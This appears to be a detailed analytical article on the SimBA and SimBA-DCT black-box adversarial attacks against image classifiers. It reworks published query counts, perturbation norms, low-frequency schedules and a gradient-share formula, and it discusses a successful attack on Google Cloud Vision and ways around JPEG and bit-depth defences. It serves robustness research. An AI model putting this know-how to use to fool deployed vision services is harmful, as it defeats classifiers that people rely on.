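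The flat pattern changes every value in its channel by half as much, about 0.23 of a level. These figures were calculated from the formula, not measured.

This is why rounding to whole brightness levels can prevent SimBA-DCT from moving away from the clean image. A slightly larger step of 0.22 would push the peaks of some patterns past half a level. The effect also depends on image size. On a 32 by 32 image, a step of 0.2 can change a value by 3.2 levels, so rounding would not erase it.

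Rounding matters much less as steps accumulate. After k accepted steps, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a value is 0.2√(k/150,528), which passes half a level at about 15 steps and reaches 2.6 levels at 400. An attacker who can query a model with unrounded images could therefore run the whole search, round the finished image and keep most of the perturbation. Rounding would add an error with a norm of about 0.44, raising a total norm of 4 to only about 4.02. But SimBA stops as soon as the label changes, so even this small error could restore the correct label, which the attacker could check by querying the model with the rounded image.

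If the target itself does the rounding, the attacker could first add a random offset of less than half a level to every value. The target would round this image back to the clean one. A cosine step would then push some values past a rounding threshold, and if the offsets are evenly spread, about 18% of the values in the affected channel would change by a full level. The image the classifier receives would change by about 0.38 in length instead of the intended 0.2, and much of the change would be noise. But the score could change, which it cannot do when the step starts from the clean image.

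### The low-frequency schedule

SimBA-DCT starts with only the cosine vectors whose two frequencies are both below rd, where r is the frequency ratio. With r = 1/8 and d = 224, this leaves 28 frequencies in each direction, or 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 vectors. SimBA-DCT draws from these at random, so the broadest waves do not necessarily come first.

The selected frequencies form a square block in the frequency grid, so they are only roughly the lowest ones. The block includes the pattern with frequencies (27, 27), which varies quickly along the diagonal, but excludes (28, 0), which is coarser overall.

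If SimBA-DCT tries every direction in the block without success, it adds another 1/32 of the frequencies. Guo and colleagues describe the schedule as "the first 1/8th of all frequencies", which could mean an eighth of the frequencies per side or an eighth of all the vectors, which is 18,816. Under the second reading, an untargeted attack with 10,000 iterations would end before trying them all. The table follows the 2018 paper's definition, where r applies to each side, so each extension adds 7 frequencies per side.

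| Frequencies per side | Vectors available | Newly added | Largest norm after using all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,352 | 2,352 | 9.7 |
| 35 | 3,675 | 1,323 | 12.1 |
| 42 | 5,292 | 1,617 | 14.5 |
| 49 | 7,203 | 1,911 | 17.0 |
| 56 | 9,408 | 2,205 | 19.4 |

The first limit is 0.2√2,352 ≈ 9.7. At 1.4 to 1.5 queries per vector, using up the block takes roughly 3,300 to 3,500 queries. An attacker with a norm limit of 5 must stop after 625 accepted steps and would probably never need an extension. Under the per-side reading, an untargeted attack with 10,000 iterations reaches at most 63 frequencies per side and a targeted attack with 30,000 reaches at most 105, so neither tries the finest half of the frequencies.

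The attack runs out of vectors much sooner on small images. With d = 32, the first block has only 48 vectors, which limits the norm to about 1.4.

The extensions are useful because a small block may contain no adversarial example close enough to the image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested this by restricting the white-box attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to blocks of different sizes. It succeeded on 100% of images at r = 1/8, 95.5% at r = 1/16 and 56.0% at r = 1/32, where only 147 dimensions remain. The attack uses gradients, so these failures are more likely due to the restriction than to a poor search. SimBA searches much less precisely, so it could fail at r = 1/8 on images where the white-box attack succeeds.

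### How the perturbations look

Guo and colleagues show several randomly selected images with the perturbations from each version. Pixel SimBA produces sparse, sharp specks, each in a single colour channel, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. SimBA-DCT changes few frequencies, but its perturbation covers every pixel. In the first block, the shortest wave along either side takes about 17 pixels to complete a cycle, so the sum of a few hundred waves looks like soft, coloured blotches when amplified enough to be visible. Guo, Frank and Weinberger also found that patterns became smoother as r decreased.

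The blotches are probably strongest at the corners of the image, where all low-frequency cosine patterns are close to their largest absolute value. If the signs of the accepted steps are roughly random, the typical change at a corner is twice the average for the whole image, or about 5 brightness levels after 400 steps. The distribution could be different for a classifier that is especially sensitive to the centre, because SimBA chooses each sign by its effect on the score.

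Guo and colleagues call both kinds of perturbation imperceptible, but they base this on example images and report no test with human viewers. Which kind is easier to notice probably depends on the picture. A strong speck can disappear in gravel but stand out against a clear sky, where a faint, smooth tint may go unnoticed. A larger tint in the same sky could be more obvious than a few specks.

### Cosines on 8 by 8 blocks

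JPEG, the common format for photographs, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the DCT to each block separately. A channel of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks with 64 patterns each, which again makes 50,176 vectors. These vectors are also orthonormal, so SimBA could use them with the same norm bound.

A block pattern is zero outside its own block, so its steps are much more concentrated. With d = 8 in the formula, a step of 0.2 changes a value by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The flat pattern changes all 64 values by 0.025, or about 6 levels. Both changes are large enough to survive rounding to 8 bits, unlike a step along a whole-image wave.

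Keeping 1/8 of the frequencies per side in each block leaves only the flat pattern. Over the whole image, this gives 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 vectors, as many as SimBA-DCT has in its first block. But the perturbation would consist of tinted squares with sharp edges instead of smooth waves. If an attack is described only as using "low DCT frequencies", it could be either version, and the two may give different results.

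JPEG compression also rounds the coefficients in each block, generally more coarsely for fine patterns than for broad ones. A single changed pixel contributes to nearly all 64 patterns in its block, so compression can remove much of the change. A broad wave contributes mainly to the lowest frequencies, which JPEG preserves better.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger used the label-only boundary attack to test whether low-frequency changes survive such processing. They placed either JPEG compression at quality 75 or rounding to 3 bits in front of the classifier. With ordinary noise, the attack made no progress against either defence. With low-frequency noise, it reached a mean squared error of about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 12.

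This is good evidence that broad waves survive such processing, but it does not show how well SimBA would work. A norm of 12 is about three times what untargeted pixel SimBA needs against an undefended network. Rounding to 3 bits leaves values about 36 brightness levels apart, so a pixel step of 51 always changes the rounded value unless it reaches the end of the scale. Pixel SimBA might therefore get past the 3-bit defence that stopped the boundary attack with ordinary noise, while SimBA-DCT at ε = 0.2 could have trouble because its first steps change each pixel much less.

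## What the 2019 experiments measured

Guo and colleagues tested both versions of SimBA on standard classifiers of the time. They also tested the general method behind pixel SimBA on one commercial service. Their main target was a pretrained ResNet-50. They attacked 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set that the network classified correctly, using a step size of 0.2. In the targeted attacks, they randomly chose which wrong class to make the network predict.

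An untargeted attack could run for up to 10,000 iterations, or at most 20,000 queries, and a targeted attack for up to 30,000 iterations, or at most 60,000 queries.

### Results on ResNet-50

The untargeted comparison includes three label-only attacks: the boundary attack, its low-frequency version and Opt-attack. Bandits-TD is the version of Bandits that uses both the previous gradient estimate and the tiles.

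| Untargeted attack | What it sees | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt-attack | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| Low-frequency boundary attack | Label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL attack | Scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | Scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| Pixel SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
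| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

Pixel SimBA used about a third as many queries as Bandits-TD, the strongest competitor in this table, and SimBA-DCT used about a quarter as many. Both versions also produced smaller perturbations and failed less often.

The results were closer in the targeted comparison. The only method in it not yet introduced is AutoZOOM, which is related to ZOO and uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

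| Targeted attack | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QL attack | 20,614 | 11.39 | 98.7% |
| AutoZOOM | 13,525 | 26.74 | 100% |
| Pixel SimBA | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| SimBA-DCT | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

Pixel SimBA needed 58% as many queries as AutoZOOM and 38% as many as the QL attack. It needed nearly five times as many queries for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones, and SimBA-DCT needed nearly seven times as many.

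The choice of basis made little difference to the untargeted success rate. Pixel SimBA failed on 14 of the 1,000 images and SimBA-DCT on 22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the targeted attacks, pixel SimBA had no failures and SimBA-DCT had 35, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pixel SimBA succeeded more often in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, even though any targeted success would also count as an untargeted success. The likely reason is that targeted attacks were allowed three times as many iterations. If so, most of the 14 untargeted failures occurred because the attack reached its iteration limit, not because the image had no adversarial example nearby.

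### Medians, means and missing failures

A few difficult images can raise the average query count a lot, so Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative.

| Attack | Median queries | Average queries | Average ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel SimBA, untargeted | 944 | 1,665 | 1.8 |
| SimBA-DCT, untargeted | 582 | 1,283 | 2.2 |
| Pixel SimBA, targeted | 7,038 | 7,899 | 1.1 |
| SimBA-DCT, targeted | 4,854 | 8,824 | 1.8 |

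In the targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT had a lower median query count than pixel SimBA but a higher average. This can happen when an attack is fast on most images and very slow on a few. For example, an attack that takes 4,800 queries on each of nine images and 45,000 on a tenth has a median of 4,800 but an average of 8,820. Pixel SimBA's query counts varied much less in the targeted runs, so its average stayed close to its median. An attacker with one image and a low limit on queries would therefore start with SimBA-DCT, while one who had to fool every image in a large set would do better with pixel SimBA.

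Which method has the lower average may also depend on how failed runs were counted. Guo and colleagues describe the figure as the average number of queries until success, which should exclude failures. If they instead counted SimBA-DCT's 35 failures at 60,000 queries each, those runs added 2,100 to its average. The other 965 images would have averaged about 6,970 queries, fewer than pixel SimBA's 7,899.

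Several numbers in the paper's text differ slightly from its table. SimBA-DCT's untargeted average is 1,232 queries in the text but 1,283 in the table. The text also gives its targeted failure rate as about 2.5%, but the reported success rate of 96.5% implies 3.5%. One caption lists pixel SimBA's success rate as consistently 100%, which is true only of the targeted attacks. These discrepancies don't change the ranking, but the difference between 1,232 and 1,283 is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few per cent.

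If the frequency ratio applies to each side of the image, the first block of low-frequency directions in SimBA-DCT holds 2,352 vectors, and the attack can make at most 4,704 queries on them after its first query on the clean image. The median targeted run took 4,854 queries, so at least half of the targeted runs used up the block and went on to higher frequencies. The median untargeted run took 582, too few to try every vector in the block, so most untargeted runs never left it.

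### How often a step lowers the score

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of single steps on ResNet-50, and their results fit SimBA-DCT's speed in untargeted attacks. For 98% of the low-frequency cosine directions they sampled, at least one of adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true-class score, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The score also fell more steeply on average along the cosine directions.

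The calculation that gave about 1.64 queries per iteration for pixels gives 1.51 for cosines. The cosine figure is close to the top of the reported range of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, but the pixel figure is clearly above it.

The pixel figure is easier to explain if "update" means an iteration that ends in an accepted step. Skipped vectors are then not counted, however many there are. A random first sign is right half the time, so an accepted step takes 1.5 queries on average, or slightly fewer if both signs sometimes work. On this reading, the reported range fits both bases but understates the number of queries an attack needs, because each skipped vector still takes two. With skipped vectors included, an accepted step would take about 1.54 queries in the cosine basis and 2.24 in the pixel basis.

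### Estimating the number of accepted steps

The paper does not report how many steps the attacks accepted, but the norm formula gives a rough estimate. For untargeted attacks, the estimate is about 396 steps for pixel SimBA and (3.06/0.2)² ≈ 234 for SimBA-DCT. For targeted attacks, it is about 2,270 for pixel SimBA and 1,240 for SimBA-DCT.

These estimates are probably too low, partly because clipping shortens some pixel steps. Calculating steps from an average norm also underestimates the average number of steps. For example, two runs with 100 and 900 accepted steps have norms of 2 and 6, which average 4. A norm of 4 corresponds to 400 steps, but the runs averaged 500.

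Dividing the average queries by these estimates gives about 4.2 queries per accepted step for pixel SimBA and 5.5 for SimBA-DCT, far more than the 2.24 and 1.54 calculated from the single-step measurement. The few very long runs account for some of the gap but affect the medians less. For pixel SimBA, a median of 944 queries at 2.24 per accepted step gives about 421 steps and a norm of 4.1, close to the reported average of 3.98. For SimBA-DCT, a median of 582 queries at 1.54 per accepted step gives about 378 steps and a norm of 3.9, well above the reported average of 3.06.

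SimBA-DCT therefore seems to accept clearly fewer than 98% of its vectors over a whole attack. The 98% figure comes from steps taken from a clean image, where almost any broad wave apparently helps when it is either added or subtracted. Later in an attack, when the image has already been changed, more of the waves may fail both ways. Guo and colleagues did not measure the acceptance rate during an attack, so this explanation is a guess.

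### How fair the baselines were

Guo and colleagues ran the competing QL attack, Bandits-TD and low-frequency boundary attack themselves, with default settings. They copied the results for Opt-attack and AutoZOOM from the papers that introduced them, and the boundary attack's result from a re-run reported in the Opt-attack paper. AutoZOOM's figures are for Inception v3, while all the others are for ResNet-50. Inception v3 was the hardest of the networks for SimBA to fool, so AutoZOOM's target was probably harder to attack.

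The label-only attacks are a poor comparison for judging SimBA's algorithm because they don't use the scores that guide it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and include them for completeness. The number of queries for the boundary attack and its low-frequency version depends on when the attacker decides the perturbation is small enough. The low-frequency version's 30,000 queries look like a budget chosen in advance.

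Oddly, the QL attack needed more queries for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones (28,174 against 20,614) and failed far more often (14.6% against 1.3%). An attacker could have done better on both measures by running the targeted version with a random wrong class as the target. The targeted perturbations were larger, with an average norm of 11.39 against 8.27, so a tighter norm limit on untargeted attacks may explain part of the difference. Even so, the default settings evidently did not suit the untargeted task, and poor tuning accounts for part of SimBA's seventeenfold advantage over the QL attack there.

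Bandits-TD also did much worse in Guo and colleagues' tests than in the paper that introduced it. *Prior Convictions* reported an average of 993 queries on ResNet-50 under an L2 limit, with failures on 9.7% of images. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 5,251 queries, with failures on 19.5%. The 993-query average is lower than that of either version of SimBA.

Bandits-TD's average of 993 queries counts only successes within 10,000 queries, so it leaves out the most difficult tenth of the images. SimBA's averages include nearly all of its images, some of which took many thousands of queries, and they would also be lower if they covered only the easiest 90%. The averages therefore don't show that Bandits-TD was the faster attack. The original figures do cast doubt on the claim that SimBA needs three to four times fewer queries than Bandits-TD, since a well-tuned run might have been much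 closer.

The attacks did not share a norm limit. Bandits-TD keeps its perturbation within a preset limit but does nothing to keep it far below that limit, so its average norm of exactly 5.00 suggests a limit of 5. Pixel SimBA's average of 3.98 is lower, but some of its successes may have norms well above 5, and we can't tell from the averages how many a limit of 5 would rule out. Later re-runs of SimBA are a better guide to how it ranks.

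### Other networks and smaller images

Guo and colleagues repeated the untargeted attacks on two other ImageNet networks, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3, and plotted the success rate against the number of queries. DenseNet-121 was about as vulnerable as ResNet-50. Pixel SimBA fooled it on almost every image within 6,000 queries, and SimBA-DCT within 4,000. Inception v3 took more queries to fool, with some images needing more than 10,000. Both attacks still had a high success rate on all three networks within 20,000 queries.

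Image size may account for part of Inception v3's resistance. Its standard input of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, compared with 150,528 for a 224 by 224 image. If the gradient has the same length but spreads over more values, each pixel step lowers the score by less. The linear approximation then predicts about a third more accepted steps for pixel SimBA, probably too few to explain the whole difference.

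Guo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained for CIFAR-10's small images, without retuning either attack. The ranking of the pixel and frequency bases reversed on this dataset.

| Targeted attack on CIFAR-10 | Average queries | Median queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel SimBA | 322 | 297 | 2.04 | 100% |
| SimBA-DCT | 353 | 312 | 2.21 | 100% |

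SimBA-DCT used about 10% more queries and produced slightly larger perturbations, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the lower dimension of the images. A 32 by 32 colour image has only 3,072 values, and the first low-frequency block has 48 vectors. A norm of 2.21 corresponds to at least 122 accepted steps. To have enough directions, an average run would have to extend the block three times, to 147 vectors, which loosens the restriction to low frequencies early in the attack.

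The cap of 10,000 queries could not have affected these results, because the attack runs out of vectors first. It makes at most two queries for each of the 3,072 vectors, or 6,144 in total.

On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM averaged 259 queries, about a fifth fewer than pixel SimBA, but its average perturbation norm was 3.53, or 73% larger. A larger step size would also make SimBA need fewer queries but increase its perturbation, so these figures alone don't show which attack is better on this dataset.

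### Google Cloud Vision

The last experiment attacked a paid service rather than a network on the researchers' own machines. Ilyas and colleagues had already fooled Google Cloud Vision with a targeted attack in 2018. Guo and colleagues claimed only to be the first to achieve a high success rate over a set of images with very few queries.

Google Cloud Vision returns only its top labels, so the attacker cannot track the score of every class. Unlike an ImageNet classifier's probabilities, its scores don't add up to one, because several labels can apply to the same image. In one example, it scored a photograph of camera equipment 87% for "Camera Accessory" and 82% for "Product".

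Guo and colleagues therefore changed the goal to removing the three labels that ranked highest for the original image, and SimBA minimised the highest score among those three. This objective does not capture all progress. If the three labels have scores of 87%, 82% and 67%, SimBA rejects a step that lowers only the second or third, because the maximum stays at 87%.

On 50 random images, SimBA succeeded about 70% of the time within 5,000 calls, while the low-frequency boundary attack succeeded about 25% of the time. Guo and colleagues quote a price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, so 5,000 calls cost $7.50. They estimated that other attacks could cost up to $150 per image, which corresponds to 100,000 calls, so they compared SimBA only with the attack they had found to need the fewest calls.

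A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81% for SimBA and from about 15% to 38% for the boundary attack. The intervals do not overlap, so SimBA's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true success rate could be only slightly above half.

Guo and colleagues judged the boundary attack fairly leniently, counting it as successful once its perturbation was no larger than the largest in any successful SimBA run. But the boundary attack used only the classifier's labels, while SimBA used the scores, so the gap between the two attacks reflects the value of the scores as well as the quality of the search.

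In the camera example, the attack replaced the top labels with "Weapon" and "Gun", both at 94%. The service had already given the unaltered photograph both labels, with "Gun" at 61% and "Weapon" at 53%. SimBA only had to lower the scores of the camera-related labels for these two wrong labels to rise to the top.

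## Why low-frequency directions save queries, and when they do not

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, SimBA-DCT used fewer queries than pixel SimBA, but on CIFAR-10 it used slightly more. Guo, Frank and Weinberger explained why low frequencies help by analogy with image compression. JPEG can discard much of the high-frequency signal because most of the recognisable content in photographs is in the low frequencies. A network trained on photographs may therefore respond mainly to low frequencies, in which case an attacker who changes only those would waste fewer queries.

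This argument is incomplete because a network can be very sensitive to a feature that barely varies in its training images. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in a broad patch of colour and by 0.01 in a fine texture. A linear classifier that gives both differences equal influence on its score must have a weight 100 times larger on the texture, so a small change to the texture moves the score 100 times as far as the same change to the colour. SimBA depends on this sensitivity, which the gradient measures, rather than on what the photograph contains.

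### The share of the gradient in the low-frequency block

Let g be the gradient of the true-class score at the current image. To first order, a step of length ε along a basis vector q lowers the score by ε|g·q| with one sign and raises it by the same amount with the other. So the best vectors to test are those with a large |g·q|.

The slopes g·q have the same root-mean-square size, ‖g‖/√D, in the pixel basis and the full cosine basis, because their squares add up to ‖g‖² over the D vectors of any complete orthonormal basis. By this measure, an attacker who drew from all the cosine vectors would have no advantage over one who used pixels.

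The advantage comes from leaving most of the cosine vectors out. Suppose the attacker keeps m of the D vectors, and the squares of g·q over these m vectors add up to s‖g‖². The number s is the block's share of the squared gradient. The root-mean-square slope in the block is ‖g‖√(s/m), and dividing this by ‖g‖/√D gives the gain over pixels:

gain = √(sD/m)

For example, let g = (3, 1) for the two-pixel image from earlier. In the pixel basis, the squared slopes are 9 and 1. In the other basis, the slope is 4/√2 along "both equally" and 2/√2 along "one up, one down", so the squared slopes are 8 and 2. Both pairs add up to 10. If the attacker keeps only "both equally", then s = 8/10 = 0.8 and D/m = 2, so the gain is √1.6, or about 1.26.

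For SimBA-DCT's first block, with r = 1/8, D/m is 64 and the gain is 8√s. Low frequencies beat pixels when s, the block's share of the squared gradient, exceeds 1/64 (about 1.6%), its share if every direction had the same slope. If the block holds a quarter of the squared gradient, the gain is 4. In the linear approximation, an attack that needs 400 pixel steps would then need 100 cosine steps, and the norm of its perturbation would fall from 4 to 2.

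| Frequency ratio r | Directions kept | Share needed to match pixels | Gain | Gain if s = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 37,632 | 1/4 | 2√s | 1 |
| 1/4 | 9,408 | 1/16 | 4√s | 2 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 1/64 | 8√s | 4 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1/256 | 16√s | 8 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1/1,024 | 32√s | 16 |

The last column overstates the advantage of small blocks, because a smaller block contains less of the gradient. Halving r leaves a quarter of the directions, so the gain increases only if the new block keeps more than a quarter of the old block's share of the gradient.

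### What the first-order picture leaves out

The formula compares root-mean-square slopes, but the expected fall in score from a random vector depends on the mean of |g·q|. The mean is lower when a few vectors hold most of the gradient, because a random draw rarely includes them. Suppose the low-frequency block holds a quarter of the squared gradient, and the slopes follow a bell curve both inside and outside it. The mean slope over the whole DCT basis is then about 8% lower than in a basis where all the slopes follow one bell curve, so drawing from all the cosine vectors could be slightly worse than drawing random directions.

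The formula also ignores curvature. In a linear model, SimBA would never skip a direction, but on ResNet-50 both signs failed for 27% of the sampled pixel directions and 2% of the low-frequency ones. Steeper slopes explain much of this difference. If the score curves upwards equally along every direction, both signs fail only where the slope is too small to outweigh the curvature. If the slopes are also normally distributed, making them all four times as steep would reduce the failures from 27% to about 7%. The measured 2% suggests that the low-frequency slopes were more than four times as steep or that the score curves less along low-frequency directions.

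SimBA-DCT's actual advantage was much smaller than a gain of 4 would predict. In the untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the average norms imply that pixel SimBA accepted about 1.7 times as many steps as SimBA-DCT, and its median query count was 1.6 times as high. A gain of 1.7 corresponds to a share of only about 4.5% for the block. The block may really hold that little, or a few of its waves may hold most of its share. The gradient also changes as the perturbation grows, so a block that is steep at the clean image may be much less steep after 200 steps. The formula correctly predicts which basis is faster on ImageNet, but it predicts the size of the advantage poorly.

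### Random noise and a restricted white-box attack

Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested this argument by adding random noise to 1,000 ImageNet images and measuring how often ResNet-50's predicted label changed. Without using the model's scores, they drew noise of a fixed L2 norm from low-frequency blocks of different sizes. At every norm, noise from the full space had the lowest success rate. The success rate over all norms up to 20 was highest near r = 1/8, the ratio SimBA-DCT later used for its first block.

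The test supports the claim that low frequencies contain more adversarial directions. The peak at r = 1/8 is harder to explain with the gradient alone, because if the squared slope per direction rose steadily towards the lowest frequencies, results would keep improving as the blocks got smaller. Either the slopes stop rising below r = 1/8, or the linear approximation breaks down at these noise levels. The second is plausible because a norm of 20 is more than six times SimBA-DCT's average norm.

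Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted a white-box attack to low frequencies. With r = 1/8, it still succeeded on every image, but its average squared error was 2.5 times as large as in the full space.

The increase in squared error gives a rough estimate of s. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance h from the image, the shortest path to it inside the block has length h/√s, because the steepest slope inside the block is √s times the norm of the full gradient. The squared error therefore grows by a factor of 1/s, and a factor of 2.5 gives s = 0.4. The gain for SimBA-DCT would then be about 5.

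The ratio of the squared errors may be weak evidence about the gradient, because the white-box attack that produced them probably stopped well short of the best solution. The errors correspond to norms of about 2.05 without the restriction and 3.23 with it. SimBA-DCT, which uses only scores, reached an average norm of 3.06 on the same type of network. The averages are not directly comparable, but a white-box attack should find much shorter perturbations than a random search.

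### Savings in two other black-box attacks

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also added low-frequency noise to the boundary attack and to NES, and both became faster on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Median queries, ordinary noise | Median queries, low-frequency noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, untargeted | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6 times |
| NES, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8 times |

The NES comparison is fairer because both versions ended with nearly the same average norm (6.85 with ordinary noise and 6.92 with low-frequency noise). The low-frequency version also succeeded more often, on 98.6% of images instead of 94.7%. It used r = 1/2, so by the formula the gain can be at most 2, even if the block holds the whole gradient. If progress per update is proportional to the gain, a 1.8-fold reduction in queries means that the lower half of the frequencies along each side holds about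 80% of the squared gradient.

The boundary attack's larger reduction also comes from using fewer queries per iteration. The ordinary version uses two, one after adding noise and one after moving towards the original image. The low-frequency version keeps the size of its noise fixed and needs only one. If halving the queries per iteration had no other effect, the low frequencies would account for a factor of about 1.8, the same as for NES. The low-frequency version also chose its frequency ratio separately for each image.

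Low-frequency noise helped more when the attacker wanted a very small perturbation. The low-frequency version needed fewer than 3,000 queries to reach the average squared error that the ordinary version reached after 30,000.

The energy share may also explain why low-frequency noise got past JPEG compression and rounding to 3 bits when ordinary noise did not, even though the attacker did not know which one the defender used. If processing removes mostly high frequencies, changes at those frequencies no longer reach the network, and the low-frequency block holds a larger share of what remains. For example, if the processing removes 90% of the squared gradient outside the block, s rises from 25% to 77% and the gain rises from 4 to 7. Both defences also round values, and a gradient cannot describe rounding properly, so this explains the trend but not why ordinary noise failed completely.

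### Low frequencies or just fewer dimensions

A smaller search space could help an attacker regardless of which frequencies it contains. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this with four masks that each kept the same number of DCT components. Three kept low, middle and high frequencies respectively, and the fourth kept a random selection. They tried several mask sizes on images of 299 by 299 pixels, including 128 by 128 components, which is about 18% of the total.

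They applied the masks to an iterative white-box attack that uses momentum, and limited the perturbation's L∞ norm to 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking it and then enlarging it, gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on the DCT itself.

Searching fewer dimensions is therefore not enough to save queries, which agrees with the formula. A random selection of m of the D directions holds on average a share m/D of the squared gradient, so its gain for SimBA is 1, meaning no savings. A block of m directions saves queries only if it holds more than that share.

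However, the unrestricted attack did better than any of the masked ones on NASNet, an ImageNet network with ordinary training. Low-frequency perturbations also transferred no better between such networks. Sharma and colleagues concluded that low frequencies help only against defended models. SimBA-DCT seems to contradict this, since it was faster than pixel SimBA on an undefended ResNet-50.

The mask affects the two attackers differently because only the white-box attacker knows the gradient. That attacker can already move straight against it, so the mask only removes part of the available slope. Under an L2 limit, the fall in score for a perturbation of given length is multiplied by √s. SimBA draws directions at random, so removing flat directions improves the average draw. With r = 1/8 and s = 1/4, the same mask halves the white-box attacker's progress and quadruples SimBA's.

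Against a network trained partly on adversarial examples (adversarial training), white-box attacks sometimes worked better with the low-frequency mask than without it. This happened in single-step untargeted attacks and ten-step targeted attacks. It could not happen if the network were linear, because the unrestricted attacker could always choose the same low-frequency perturbation. The steps were probably too long for the gradient to remain accurate. Changing every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 32, roughly ten times the average for SimBA-DCT.

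Sharma and colleagues also tested four leading defences from a 2017 competition, all of which process the image before passing it to the adversarially trained network. These defences added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations, and the competition winner, a trained denoiser, added none.

They suggest that adversarial training removes vulnerabilities mainly outside the low frequencies. Suppose the block has a squared gradient of 1 and the remaining directions have 3, so s = 1/4. If training reduces the 3 to 1 and leaves the block alone, s rises to 1/2. Pixel SimBA's slopes then fall by 29% while SimBA-DCT's stay the same, so the gain rises from 4 to about 5.7. This fits the finding that low-frequency attacks worked about equally well on both kinds of network, while the unrestricted attack was much weaker on the adversarially trained one.

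However, Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency changes at an L∞ limit of 16/255, but not the unrestricted ones. An L∞ comparison therefore unfairly favours low frequencies if the attacker wants to avoid notice. This objection applies less to SimBA-DCT because SimBA's L2 norms are much smaller.

### Evidence about gradients

A large high-frequency gradient is not always useful to an attacker. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compared how well different versions of the gradient predict a network's output in a first-order approximation. It tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. Removing the high frequencies left the error fairly close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with noise, zeros, shuffled values or random smooth blobs gave at least twice the error of the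 filtered gradient.

SimBA's steps have a finite length. A high-frequency slope may be steep at one point but reverse a short distance away, and a step of 0.2 then gains little from it. The relevant share therefore includes only slopes that persist over a whole step, and two networks with the same s could respond quite differently to SimBA-DCT.

Results from studies of finished perturbations are less consistent. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that perturbations against a vision transformer spread over almost the entire DCT spectrum, while those against ResNet-50 spread less widely. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) found nearly the opposite with an attack on the phase of the image's Fourier components. The perturbations against ResNet-50 were concentrated in high frequencies, while those against the other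 models were concentrated in low frequencies.

The disagreement may arise because a perturbation depends on the attack as well as the network. For example, many attacks keep only the sign of each gradient value, which turns smooth transitions into sharp edges and adds high frequencies that the gradient did not contain. Neither result is therefore a good substitute for measuring the gradient.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that vision transformers learn fewer high-frequency features and links this to their resistance to high-frequency perturbations. Its visualisations show clear lines and edges in the first blocks of convolutional networks, but these are hard to find in the first blocks of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. If the gradients follow the same pattern, low frequencies would make up a larger share of the gradient in transformers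 than in convolutional networks.

For adversarially trained networks, the evidence is indirect. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) studied transfer attacks in which the attacker randomly shrinks and pads the image before computing each gradient on a surrogate model. The shrinking and padding raised the average success rate on four other networks from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained.

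Jiang and Chen offer a candidate explanation: random resizing averages out noise in the gradients of ordinary networks, while the gradients of adversarially trained networks have little noise to remove. If much of this noise is fine-grained, adversarially trained networks should have a larger share of their gradients at low frequencies, as the results of Sharma and colleagues also suggest. Jiang and Chen describe their analysis of gradient frequencies as consistent with this explanation, not as direct support for it.

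### Images without a low-frequency solution

The share s varies from image to image and can be small for some images even when the average is high. If the first block holds only 1% of an image's squared gradient, the gain is 0.8 and pixel steps are better. The attack can also use up the block's directions before the label changes, as probably happened in many of SimBA-DCT's targeted attacks.

In the extreme case of r = 1/32, the white-box attack fails on 44% of images. With so few dimensions, the remaining part of the gradient may be too weak, or the nearby boundary may curve away. SimBA-DCT is less likely to fail this way because it starts with a larger block of frequencies and extends it later.

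The same formula applies to each extension. On a 224 by 224 image, the first extension adds 1,323 directions, which must hold more than about 0.9% of the squared gradient to beat pixels. But the attack has already used more than 3,000 queries before it reaches them. An image that needs fine detail therefore takes SimBA-DCT many queries even if the later directions are good, which may explain why its average query count was so far above its median in targeted attacks.

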